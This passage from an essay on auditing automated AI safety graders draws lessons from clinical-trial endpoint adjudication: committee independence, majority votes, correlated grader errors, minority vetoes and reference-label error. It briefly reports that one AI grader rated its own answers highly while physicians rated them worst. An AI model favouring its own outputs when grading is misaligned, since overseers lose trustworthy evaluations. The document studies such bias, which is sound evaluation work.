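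This is only indirect evidence about visible verdicts. An expected behaviour describes what any good answer would do, much like a definition in a charter, whereas a verdict is a judgement on whether one particular answer is good. A grader may need that description, but an audit should hide the verdict from the people checking it.

Redaction also can't remove the expectations that graders have from their own training. The study cites Alloula and colleagues (2026), who gave graders altered definitions of safety. Following these definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the labels, but the graders changed only 5% on average. Presenting the same rubric as a neutral sorting task more than doubled their responsiveness to the altered definitions. Leaving the word "safety" out of a grader's instructions may therefore help, if the rubric is clear without it.

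### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

An endpoint committee depends financially on the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. Under the ICH guideline, the sponsor documents its agreement with the committee before the work starts and keeps ultimate responsibility for the reliability of the data. The committee's independence comes mostly from separating roles.

*Impact of renin-angiotensin system inhibitors continuation versus discontinuation on outcome*, a trial of whether patients should stop certain blood-pressure drugs before surgery, does not allow the physicians on its adjudication committee to also be investigators. The protocol of *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention* forbids the three cardiologists on its adjudication committee from sharing trial information with anyone outside the committee,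 including the lead investigator.

An AI developer that grades its own model, as Anthropic does with Claude, fills more roles than a drug company does in a clinical trial with outside adjudicators: it builds the model, chooses the tests, writes the rubric, runs the grader and decides what to publish. The grader may also share training data and methods with the model it grades, whereas a drug company does not train the cardiologists it pays to adjudicate endpoints.

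*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* is a small study with a similar problem. Its author designed it, funded it through his own company, checked the test prompts and was one of the three people who labelled the 50 responses. He agreed with the stricter of the two outside clinicians on 47 responses, so those two largely determined the majority label. He therefore used the outside clinicians' labels as the main reference and released each person's labels separately. Readers can confirm that the automated graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician without relying on the author's labels.

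A developer could keep its own grader and still separate the roles. It would fix the grader and the rubric before testing, then let an outside group draw the audit sample, hold the list of models and verdicts, and label the outputs blind. The outside group might still depend on the developer for money, as an endpoint committee depends on a trial's sponsor. The contract should therefore require that both the grader's results and the group's be published, whatever they show. Otherwise the developer could withhold an unfavourable audit, and readers would have the same trouble getting the results as Funada and colleagues, who emailed 121 requests for missing trial data and got enough information in response to only one.

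## Using several reviewers and settling their disagreements

How much a second or third reviewer helps depends on whether the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% false-positive rate and their errors are independent. The majority labels a non-event as an event only if at least two of them get it wrong. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three do is 0.1³ = 0.001. The majority therefore mislabels 2.8% of non-events, just over a quarter of one reviewer's rate.

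A trial can get this benefit without three reviews of every case. If the first two reviewers agree, a third cannot change the majority. In this example, the first two disagree on 18% of non-events (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the average non-event needs 2.18 reviews.

If the three reviewers always make the same mistakes, they are wrong together 10% of the time and the extra reviews achieve nothing. Kahan and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, in which some cases are harder than others for every reviewer, to simulate the situations in between. Under that model, the majority's false-positive rate is:

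| Correlation between reviewers' errors | Majority of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.10 | 4.7% |
| 0.50 | 8.8% |
| 0.90 | just under 10% |
| 1 | 10% |

The simulated trial had 1,000 patients and a real difference between treatments, with the event occurring in 50% of the control group and 41.2% of the treated group. If reviewers classified every patient correctly, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference (its power). With false-positive and false-negative rates of 20%, going from one reviewer to three raised power from 40.1% to 55.9% when the correlation between reviewers was 0.10, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when it was 0.90. Even at the lower correlation, going from five reviewers to seven added only 3.7 percentage points.

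Kahan and colleagues conclude that a trial will rarely gain much from more than three reviewers, partly because published correlations between reviewers are often above 0.50 (0.50 to 0.83 for central readers of bowel endoscopies). But these figures measure overall agreement, which includes cases that both readers got right. Two readers who each make independent errors on 10% of patients would have a kappa of 0.64 if half the patients had the event. Researchers therefore need reference labels to tell whether a high kappa reflects accurate reviewers or shared errors.

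### Counting the site's vote

Kahan and colleagues also simulated a mixed panel, in which the site investigator has one vote and two central reviewers have the others. They compared it with one site investigator, one central reviewer and three central reviewers:

| Error rates | Best option | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Central reviewers 10%, site 20% | Three central reviewers, at lower correlations | Close second |
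| Site 10%, central reviewers 20% | Usually the site alone | Second |
| Site misses fewer events, central reviewers raise fewer false alarms | Mixed panel | Best at every correlation |

In the last row, the site misses 10% of events and wrongly reports 20% of non-events, while each central reviewer misses 20% and wrongly reports 10%. If all errors are independent, the mixed panel has a false-positive rate of 4.6% and a false-negative rate of 7.2%, for a total of 11.8%. Three central reviewers have rates of 2.8% and 10.4%, for a total of 13.2%. Trial teams often don't know whether the site or the central reviewers are more accurate. Kahan and colleagues suggest using the mixed panel in that case because it did reasonably well in all three scenarios.

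An evaluation could do the same by counting the automated grader as one vote, having one person review each transcript, and calling in a second person when the first disagrees with the grader. This is a sensible way to produce final labels, but it would bias an audit in the grader's favor. Whenever the two people disagreed, the grader's vote would decide the reference label, so the audit would score the grader as correct.

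### Three ways to settle a disagreement

The simplest procedure is to give the case to a third reader, as POINT did. With a yes-or-no label, the third reader always produces a majority. With three or more possible labels, three people can give three different answers, which is why POINT's chair had the final decision. The third reader should not see the earlier votes, for the same reason that the first two should not see each other's.

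Alternatively, the two reviewers can confer, as in the ATTACK protocol. If they still disagree, the case can go to the chair under the charter. Conferring works well when one reviewer has overlooked a laboratory result, since the other can point it out. It is less useful when they interpret the definition differently. The chair can then apply one interpretation consistently, but the hardest cases all depend on one person's judgement.

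The full committee can also discuss the case and vote. This uses the most expertise and takes the most time, so the PACE committee held panel meetings only for cases that a third reviewer had not settled. Some committees seek consensus instead of voting, but Kahan and colleagues doubt that a group can reach it for every patient.

A charter could set out the three procedures like this:

| Procedure | Trigger | What to record |
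|---|---|---|
| Third reader | Two independent labels differ | All three labels and reasons, and what the third reader saw |
| Conferring, then the chair | Two labels differ; the chair decides if they still differ after discussion | Both original labels, who changed their mind and why, and the chair's reasons |
| Full committee vote | A third reader has not settled the case, or the charter reserves that type of case for the committee | Each member's label before the discussion, the final vote and any dissent |

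Discussion can also make a committee worse. Suppose two members have a false-positive rate of 10% and a third, more senior member has a rate of 30%. If they vote independently, the majority misclassifies 6.4% of non-events. If the other two always defer to the senior member, the committee misclassifies 30%.

Discussion can make each member more accurate but the majority less accurate, if it also makes their errors more correlated. In the beta-binomial model, three members with error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.50 produce a majority that is wrong 18.4% of the time. If discussion lowers each member's error rate to 19% but raises the correlation to 0.90, the majority is wrong 18.9% of the time. If it lowers their error rates to 18% with the same rise in correlation, the majority is wrong 18.0% of the time, slightly less often than without discussion. Kahan and colleagues also found in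 simulations that a large rise in correlation could cancel a small gain in accuracy, but not a larger one.

A committee can limit the risk of one member swaying the others by having everyone record their labels before they meet. Comparing these original labels with the later ones also shows whether members keep switching to the same person's view.

### Panels of automated graders

Evaluators increasingly use several automated graders and take the majority label. A common way to measure what the extra graders contribute is the effective number of votes,

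*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *n* is the number of graders and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine graders with independent errors count as nine votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and found a correlation of 0.391. The nine graders were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only 2.6.

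The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. However, an evaluator needs human labels to identify the best grader. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes on the same kind of question. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the reference label was the majority view of 100 people from the same pool. Some of the questions were ambiguous, but the nine graders were worth only 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

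Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models than the ones in that panel, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of answers from a general benchmark, these three graders picked the better answer 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes, even though they came from three different companies.

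The same three graders did worse on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety. Their average accuracy was 71%, and their majority was right only 68% of the time. A majority can do worse than its average member when errors often come in pairs. The following counts, per 100 pairs of answers, roughly fit the published figures:

| Graders that are wrong | Pairs of answers | Majority |
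|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Right |
| One | 8 | Right |
| Two | 17 | Wrong |
| All three | 15 | Wrong |

The majority vote corrects eight errors that one grader made alone, but it overrules a correct grader 17 times. With only 300 pairs, the three-point loss could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that voting helped.

Adding different graders can help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of smaller open-weight models on the general benchmark. A mixed panel of 11 reached 71.3% on the safety pairs. But on the general benchmark it scored 91.5%, while the three frontier models alone scored 93.3%, because the smaller models were much less accurate.

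Running one model several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from versions of Qwen3 had error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest version's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Treating every vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. When Hossain and colleagues had ten open-weight graders label samples of 100 pairs, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%. The gap was that large only for some types of question, and for mathematics it affected at most 2% of samples.

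Some safety studies now report results from panels like these. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used the majority vote of three graders and compared it with human labels on 200 responses in each language, half harmful and half harmless. The two agreed about 94% of the time on average. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) also bases its main results on a majority of three, but its graders were unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses. Three graders choosing between two labels by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time. Unanimity would be rarer with more than two labels, but most of the paper's labels still depended on a split vote.

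### Why one panel matched clinicians and another did not

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, conclude that a calibrated panel of graders is a reliable proxy for expert clinicians. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found an average correlation of −0.067 between a panel's rankings and physicians' rankings. Each panel consisted of three models, and both drew them from the same three companies.

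Rouillard and colleagues used 300 cases from South African hospitals. Two physicians reviewed each case alone, then met to agree on a diagnosis. They scored other diagnoses of the same case, mostly by AI models, from 1 to 5 for accuracy, reasoning and safety. The automated graders did the same scoring and were given the physicians' diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer.

The graders were stricter than the physicians. To correct for this, the researchers used 330 physician-scored diagnoses to fit a curve that converts each grader's score into the score physicians would typically give. They then compared the panel's ranking of eight sources of diagnoses with the physicians' ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.78 before the correction and 0.82 after.

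Feng and colleagues had 149 physicians compare answers to 620 real clinical questions. Each physician saw two answers from a pool of four AI systems and chose the better one on five dimensions, such as accuracy and completeness. Three of the four systems also served as the automated graders. The researchers gave these graders no reference answer and did not calibrate them.

| | Rouillard and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
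|---|---|---|
| Task | Score a diagnosis against the physicians' own | Choose the better of two answers |
| Reference answer | Supplied | None |
| Calibration | On 330 scored diagnoses | None |
| Systems ranked | 8 | 4 |
| Favouring their own answers | No clear sign | Strong for GPT-5.5 |
| Panel's tau | 0.78 before calibration, 0.82 after | −0.067 |

Calibration explains little of the gap, because the first panel's ranking was already close to the physicians' without it. The curve can raise or lower a grader's scores but cannot reverse their order, so it mainly corrects for how strict or lenient the grader is. In one of the paper's figure captions, the lower bound on individual graders' tau values even falls, from 0.86 before calibration to 0.79 after. Calibration would matter much more for an evaluation that reports an absolute score or violation rate.

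The reference answer probably matters more. Checking a diagnosis against the correct one is much easier than deciding, without help, which of two plausible answers a specialist would prefer. Self-preference also contributed. Physicians rated GPT-5.5's answers worst on all five dimensions, but GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness.

The −0.067 is also less precise than it looks. Four systems form six pairs, so five dimensions give 30 orderings to compare. A panel that matched the physicians on 14 and contradicted them on 16 would score −0.067, and one more match would bring the score to zero. Some of the physicians' orderings were also close to a tie. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less than a point apart on accuracy. The graders did generally agree with the physicians about which system was best.

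Even in the successful panel, graders shared severe errors. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the physicians considered a diagnosis dangerous and a grader scored its safety at least three points higher than they did. At least one grader made such an error in eight cases, and a majority of the graders did in five of those. The panel's average score was severely wrong in 4.2% of the dangerous cases, compared with 3.2% for its best member alone. A second group of physicians had a rate of 16.7%, but they re-scored only 30 diagnoses in total.

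A safety grader with a detailed rubric and an example of an acceptable answer is closer to the first study, while one that has to pick the safer of two responses without that help is closer to the second.

### Letting a minority reject an output

A majority vote works badly when most graders are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

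Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, under which the panel rejects an output if at least a set number of graders do. The table shows how the choice of rule affects three graders that each miss 20% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of harmless outputs, with independent errors:

| Rule for flagging an output | Violations caught, of 20 | Harmless outputs flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
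| All three graders flag it | 10 | 1 |
| At least two flag it | 18 | 27 |
| At least one flags it | 20 | 266 |

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses the strictest version for database code, accepting an output only if every grader accepts it. This suits a system that can tolerate discarding good outputs. In an evaluation, a one-vote veto is better for choosing cases for human review than for calculating a violation rate, since more than nine in ten of its flags in this example are false.

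With 14 graders, the best veto threshold was four. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. It also brought the panel's estimate of each model's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 points of the human figure, compared with 4.8 points for a majority vote.

That estimate is accurate mainly because the valid feedback the panel wrongly rejects roughly offsets the invalid feedback it misses. In 1,000 pieces of feedback with 75 invalid ones, the veto would reject about 23 invalid pieces and 42 valid ones. The total of 65 is close to 75, but nearly two-thirds of the rejections are wrong, and the panel still misses 52 invalid pieces. If invalid feedback became much more common, the errors would no longer balance. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find the threshold of four, so another task would need its own labels to set a threshold.

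The minority veto did have the practical advantage of being almost unaffected by missing replies, since these didn't count as vetoes. About 9.7% of the graders' replies were missing or unusable, and the majority rule effectively counted these as votes against an output. The majority rule's largest error was 14.8 points until the researchers repaired most of these replies.

### Errors that nobody disputes

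None of these procedures can correct a mistake that every reviewer makes, because nobody disputes it.

In Kohli's study, the nine graders were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The problem is worse for small panels. In the reconstruction of the three frontier graders above, out of every 100 pairs, people who reviewed only the disputed ones would read 25 and could correct 17 majority errors, but they would not see the 15 pairs on which all three graders were wrong.

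Ambiguous cases explain only some of the errors that graders make unanimously. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined errors that several graders shared. In one grader's sample, only five of 72 errors on several datasets contradicted a unanimous human label, so many of the rest may reflect ambiguity. But all 12 of its errors on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, contradicted physicians who had agreed with one another. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), all four models gave the same answer on six of 198 science questions and were marked wrong. Two of those six answers were correct but in an unexpected format. In others, the models shared an assumption, such as how to count a motor's revolutions as it speeds up.

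In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed only disagreements. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries of news articles for hallucinations, meaning claims the source does not support. One dataset had 235 summaries with existing human labels. The two models and the existing label agreed on 194, and the researchers accepted those labels as correct. Two of the researchers reviewed the other 41.

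After the review, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The existing labels probably contained mistakes, but this design could not uncover mistakes that the models also made. If 5% of the 194 agreed labels were wrong, correcting them would lower both models' accuracy by about four points, which is roughly GPT's entire gain.

The way Atasoy and colleagues settled disputes also favoured the models. The two reviewers first worked separately, but they could see the models' labels and explanations. They then discussed any disagreements. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority of five labels: the two reviewers', the two models' and the original. The reviewers' opposing votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their label became the final one, whatever the original label was, and they were counted as correct.

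OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 programming tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, for instance because their tests rejected correct solutions. Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a judgement from the task, its tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. They escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review. In parallel, AI agents investigated the same tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each.

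The engineers found 249 broken tasks (34.1% of the benchmark), and the agent-assisted review found 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both percentages include the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review covered them.

The filter may have missed some flawed tasks because it relied partly on records of failed attempts. Those records are good evidence of tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient let wrong solutions pass, so they may leave no failure to investigate. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the same benchmark, in which lenient tests were the most common problem. One person's AI-assisted audit is weaker evidence than a review by five engineers per task, but its random sample could include tasks that OpenAI's filter had passed.

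A small random sample of the unflagged tasks would have filled this gap. If the engineers had reviewed 60 of the 445 and found six broken, they would have estimated about 45 more broken tasks, raising their figure for the whole benchmark from 34% to 40%.

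## How often expert adjudicators disagree

A committee can follow its charter carefully and still give labels that another committee would reject. Measuring how often this happens requires giving the same cases to a second committee without revealing the first one's decisions. Few trials have done this on a large scale, but two diabetes trials, TECOS and RECORD, did so at the FDA's request.

### TECOS: two committees, one set of cases

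The TECOS trial compared the diabetes drug sitagliptin with placebo in 14,671 patients with diabetes and cardiovascular disease. Its main endpoint combined cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke and hospitalisation for unstable angina. A committee led by the Duke Clinical Research Institute adjudicated these events, along with hospitalisations for heart failure, without knowing who had taken the drug. The trial found sitagliptin no worse than placebo.

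The manufacturer applied to add these results to the drug's prescribing information. Heart failure was a sensitive issue because researchers had linked it to some drugs in the same class. Every drug in the class sold in the United States now carries a warning about it. In April 2017, Merck announced that the FDA had not approved the applications in their existing form (Merck, 2017). Scirica, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*, report that feedback from the FDA led the company to hire a second academic group, the TIMI Study Group in Boston. They do not specify the FDA's concerns.

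The TIMI reviewers saw neither the patient's treatment nor the first committee's decision. They used the original charter, with extra categories for events that looked real but lacked the required evidence and for urgent heart-failure visits that did not meet the definition of a hospitalisation. Two reviewers classified each case alone, met if they disagreed, and sent it to the chair if they could not reach consensus. The sampling plan depended on the type of event and the original decision:

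| Type of case | Share adjudicated again |
|---|---|
| Possible heart-failure hospitalisation, confirmed or rejected | All |
| Possible main event that the first committee rejected | All |
| Main event that the first committee confirmed | Random sample of about 10% |

This plan is good at finding main events that the first committee wrongly rejected, but it makes the new total hard to interpret. TIMI could add an event from any rejected case but remove one only from the 10% sample. Of the 2,310 main events in the final count, 1,690 kept their original label without a second review. The rise in the number of patients with a main event, from 1,390 to 1,529 in the trial's primary analysis, therefore does not show that the first committee had undercounted.

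The heart-failure cases give a fairer comparison because TIMI reviewed all of them:

| | TIMI: heart failure | TIMI: not heart failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke: heart failure | 590 | 102 | 692 |
| Duke: not heart failure | 71 | 235 | 306 |
| Total | 661 | 337 | 998 |

The Duke and TIMI committees agreed on 825 of the 998 cases, or 82.7%. TIMI downgraded 14.7% of the events Duke had confirmed and upgraded 23.2% of those Duke had rejected. The agreement expected by chance is (692 × 661 + 306 × 337) / 998², or 0.563, so kappa is (0.827 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or about 0.60.

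Most of this disagreement does not show in the totals. TIMI changed 173 labels but confirmed only 31 fewer events than Duke, because many of the changes cancelled out. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events on the drug with the rate on placebo, moved from 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.20) to 0.94 (0.78 to 1.13). That change is small compared with the width of either interval.

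Some of the disagreement had little to do with judgement. The two reviews were more than five years apart, and TIMI often had documents that Duke had not seen. Duke had also used an algorithm for part of the heart-failure work, while TIMI reviewed everything by hand. But Scirica and colleagues point out that committees with identical definitions can develop different conventions for difficult cases, and that no method exists for deciding which committee was right.

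Even so, the table puts a lower limit on the committees' error rate. If every case has a correct label, one of the two committees was wrong on each of the 173 disputed cases. Their average error rate was therefore at least half of 17.3%, or about 8.7%, and any mistakes they shared would raise it. The same reasoning applies to the people who audit graders. Pairs of annotators in *SciIntBench* agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of responses, so a typical annotator mislabelled at least 3% to 5% of them.

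All 998 cases had already raised suspicion, which makes agreement harder. If the committees had also reviewed 9,000 hospital stays that obviously had nothing to do with heart failure, and had agreed on all of them, agreement would have risen to 98.3% and kappa to 0.86, with the same 173 disputes. An audit that samples transcripts at random will contain many such easy cases, so its kappa can be much higher than TECOS's even if its reviewers are no better at difficult cases.

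### RECORD: a dispute about the files

Scirica and colleagues compare their result with RECORD, where a second committee disagreed with the first on the cause of death in 21% of cases.

A pooled analysis in 2007 linked rosiglitazone to 43% higher odds of a heart attack (Iczkovitz, Dhalla and Ross Terres, 2015, *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*). The RECORD trial seemed to contradict it: 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the control group had died of cardiovascular causes or been hospitalised for them. *Rosiglitazone* (Cohen, 2010) describes how Thomas Marciniak, a medical officer at the FDA, then read the case files of 549 patients, including a random sample of 100 and 449 whose adjudication had been disputed. He reported 70 serious problems, which favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. In eight cases, all on rosiglitazone, he found that nobody had referred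 a possible event to the adjudication committee. He calculated that about 15 more heart attacks on the drug would have made the increase in risk statistically significant.

GlaxoSmithKline, the manufacturer, denied wrongdoing and said that an FDA inspection had found no pervasive problems. BioCentury's *FDA considering lifting Avandia REMS* (2013) reports that an FDA colleague of Marciniak's wrote that he had presented his analysis as a blinded review when it was not. A reviewer who knows which treatment each patient received and suspects the drug might find more problems on one side, so the four-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it would be from a blinded review.

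The FDA required a new adjudication of RECORD, and GlaxoSmithKline paid the Duke institute to do it. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes a search of the whole trial database, by computer and by hand, so that the new committee did not depend on the trial sites to refer cases. GlaxoSmithKline removed treatment details from the files, and Duke's staff checked the redaction before the reviewers saw the files.

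*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports that the trial's original committee and a second committee at Duke disagreed on 52 (21%) of the 251 deaths that both classified. In 17 of those 52, the patient had cancer and the file contained no recent information. The original committee tended to attribute these deaths to the cancer, while Duke's committee called the cause unknown, which counted as cardiovascular under the trial's rules. The number of cardiovascular or unexplained deaths rose from 131 to 184 in the reevaluation, mostly because of how Duke's committee handled deaths with little information.

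Mahaffey and colleagues could not calculate a similar disagreement rate for heart attacks and strokes, because the original committee reviewed only hospitalisations and Duke's reviewed every suspected event. They report that 14 heart attacks and 18 strokes were counted by one committee but not the other. These were roughly 11% of the heart attack patients and 15% of the stroke patients identified by either committee.

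Causes of death were probably so difficult to judge because the files often lacked information, which extra reviewers could not have supplied. Duke's reviewers judged that they had enough information for 94% of strokes and 78% of heart attacks, but for only 46% of deaths. Duke sent sites 127 requests for more information about deaths. Only 23 produced any, and seven of those changed the cause from unknown to known.

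Duke also checked its own committee's consistency by having at least three of its physicians review a random sample again without seeing the earlier decisions. They changed the classification of one of 100 heart attacks and strokes, and two of 25 deaths. Both deaths were changed from sudden cardiac death to unknown cause, and since the trial counted both categories as cardiovascular, neither change would have affected the total number of cardiovascular deaths. The 8% rate for deaths is well below the 21% between committees, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Colleagues who share a convention will also tend to apply it again, so this kind of check can miss differences like the one that separated the two committees on cancer deaths.

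The argument continued after the repeat adjudication. MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* quotes one FDA reviewer who called the adjudication "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive". Marciniak told the same meeting that it was not truly independent, had gathered little new information and could not fix the trial's design. He had a point about its limits, since no committee can adjudicate an event that does not appear in the records. But the Duke team found no signs of bias in how the original trial had handled reported events. In November, the FDA (2013) announced it was removing some of the restrictions on prescribing the drug.

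### How disagreement varies with the question

TECOS and RECORD compared one expert committee with another. Many more trials have compared site investigators with central reviewers, which measures something slightly different because site staff have met the patient and often wrote much of the case file.

Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the standard*, pooled 39 trials of treatments based on the cancer drug pembrolizumab, all sponsored by its manufacturer. For 17.7% of 20,908 patients, the trial site and the blinded central reviewers disagreed about whether the cancer had progressed at any point, meaning that the tumours had grown by a set amount or spread. The disagreement rate ranged from 11.8% in melanoma to 22.8% in liver cancer.

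The disagreement rate barely differed between double-blind trials (17.6%) and open-label ones (17.8%), so knowledge of the treatment does not seem to have caused much of the disagreement. Access to clinical information may have contributed. In two-thirds of the disputed cases, site doctors saw progression and the central reviewers did not. A site doctor who knows that a patient's liver enzymes have just risen may be more confident that a faint new spot on the liver is a tumour. The melanoma trials were the only ones in which central reviewers received some clinical findings (skin lesions seen on examination), and these trials had the lowest disagreement on progression. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cancers differ in many other ways.

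Disagreement depends on the question as much as on the disease. Liver cancer had the most disagreement on progression but the least on whether the tumours had responded to treatment, at 5.4%, compared with 20.0% for cervical cancer. Goldmacher and colleagues attribute this partly to how rare responses were in liver cancer. Central reviewers found a response in 15.1% of liver cancer patients and 61.5% of cervical cancer patients. If sites found responses as often as central reviewers did, kappa would be about 0.79 for liver cancer and 0.58 for cervical cancer. This narrower gap suggests that rarity explains only part of the difference.

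Goldmacher and colleagues want trial teams to use these figures as benchmarks. A 22% disagreement rate on progression is ordinary in a liver cancer trial, but a melanoma trial team should investigate it. Safety audits could use similar benchmarks for each type of harm. Auditors could then judge whether 85% agreement on, say, covert requests for help with misconduct suggests careless reviewers or is about as high as people can achieve.

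Stroke trials cover an even wider range of questions. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, collected comparisons between site investigators and central adjudicators. The table puts some of them beside the other trials:

| Decision | Who was compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of death, SOCRATES | Site and central | 92% | 0.83 |
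| Cause of death, PROGRESS | Site and central | 88% | 0.79 |
| Major bleeding or not, SOCRATES | Site and central | 88% | 0.74 |
| Heart-failure hospitalisation, TECOS | Two committees | 83% | 0.60 |
| Cancer progression, 39 trials | Site and central | 82% | Not reported |
| Cause of death, RECORD | Two committees | 79% | Not reported |
| Whether treatment caused an adverse event, ENOS | Site and central | 54% | 0.31 (weighted) |

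The last decision had five possible answers, from "definitely" to "definitely not", which lowers raw agreement. But the weighted kappa, which counts close answers as partial agreement, was still only 0.31. A reviewer has to imagine what would have happened to the patient without the treatment, and no document in the file can settle that. Some safety labels require the same kind of judgement, such as whether an answer gave a would-be attacker meaningful help beyond what a search engine would have provided. Agreement on these labels is likely to be lower than on whether an agent deleted a file.

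Agreement can also depend on the evidence reviewers receive. In REVASCAT, a trial in which assessors graded disability after a stroke, central adjudicators agreed with the site's grade for 63% of patients when they worked from phone recordings and 87% when they worked from video.

### How trials monitor their readers

Cancer trials keep checking the radiologists who do the central reading. In the trials that Goldmacher and colleagues pooled, each had a pool of typically four to ten. Two read each patient's scans, and a third settled certain disagreements, such as a different date of progression. Any radiologist in the pool could act as a first reader on one case and as the third reader on another. The monitoring used three measures:

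| Measure | Problem it can reveal | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases: a reader gets an old case again after a delay long enough to forget it | Inconsistency, or a standard that has drifted | A reader who makes the same mistake both times |
| Dispute rate: the share of cases that need a third reader | An unclear rule or a reader who has changed | Errors that both readers make |
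| Selection rate: how often the third reader sides with each of the first two | A reader who is out of line with the others | A pool in which most readers are wrong |

A rise in the dispute rate could lead to an investigation and then to retraining. In retraining, the readers reviewed the rules and discussed some of the disputed cases after those cases were locked.

A reader's selection rate is informative only if it covers enough disputes. If both readers in a dispute are equally likely to be right, a reader has about a 0.3% chance of losing at least 35 of 50 disputes through luck. The chance of losing at least seven of ten is 17%, although the loss rate is the same. A reader who loses often may also be the only one applying the rule correctly, so a high loss rate is a reason to review the disputed cases before retraining anyone.

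A safety audit could adopt all three measures with little extra work. Its organisers could mix 5% of earlier transcripts back into each reviewer's queue a few weeks later, under new random ID numbers. They could also use the same transcripts to check whether a developer has updated the model behind the automated grader.

### What imperfect labels do to a grader's score

Audits usually treat the human label as the truth. If the people are sometimes wrong, the audit charges their mistakes to the grader.

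Take 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are violations. The human reviewers have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so they correctly label 90 of the violations and wrongly label 45 of the 900 harmless transcripts as violations. The grader makes no mistakes at all:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 90 | 10 |
| Grader: safe | 45 | 855 |

Reviewers labelled 135 transcripts as violations, and the grader flagged 90 of them. The grader is perfect, but its measured sensitivity is only 90/135, or 67%, because the 45 transcripts it appears to have missed are harmless ones that reviewers mislabelled. Its measured specificity is 855/865, or 99%, so the reviewers' errors lower measured sensitivity much more than measured specificity.

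For a perfect grader, apparent sensitivity equals the precision of the human labels. With prevalence *P*, human sensitivity *Se* and human specificity *Sp*, it is

*P* × *Se* / [*P* × *Se* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *Sp*)].

This depends heavily on how common violations are:

| True share of violations | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect grader |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 2% | 27% |

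Suppose evaluators audit one grader on two models, with violation rates of 10% and 2%. Even if the grader is perfect on both, errors in the reference labels will make it appear to miss a third of the violations from the first model and nearly three-quarters of those from the second. The evaluators might wrongly conclude that the grader favours the safer model.

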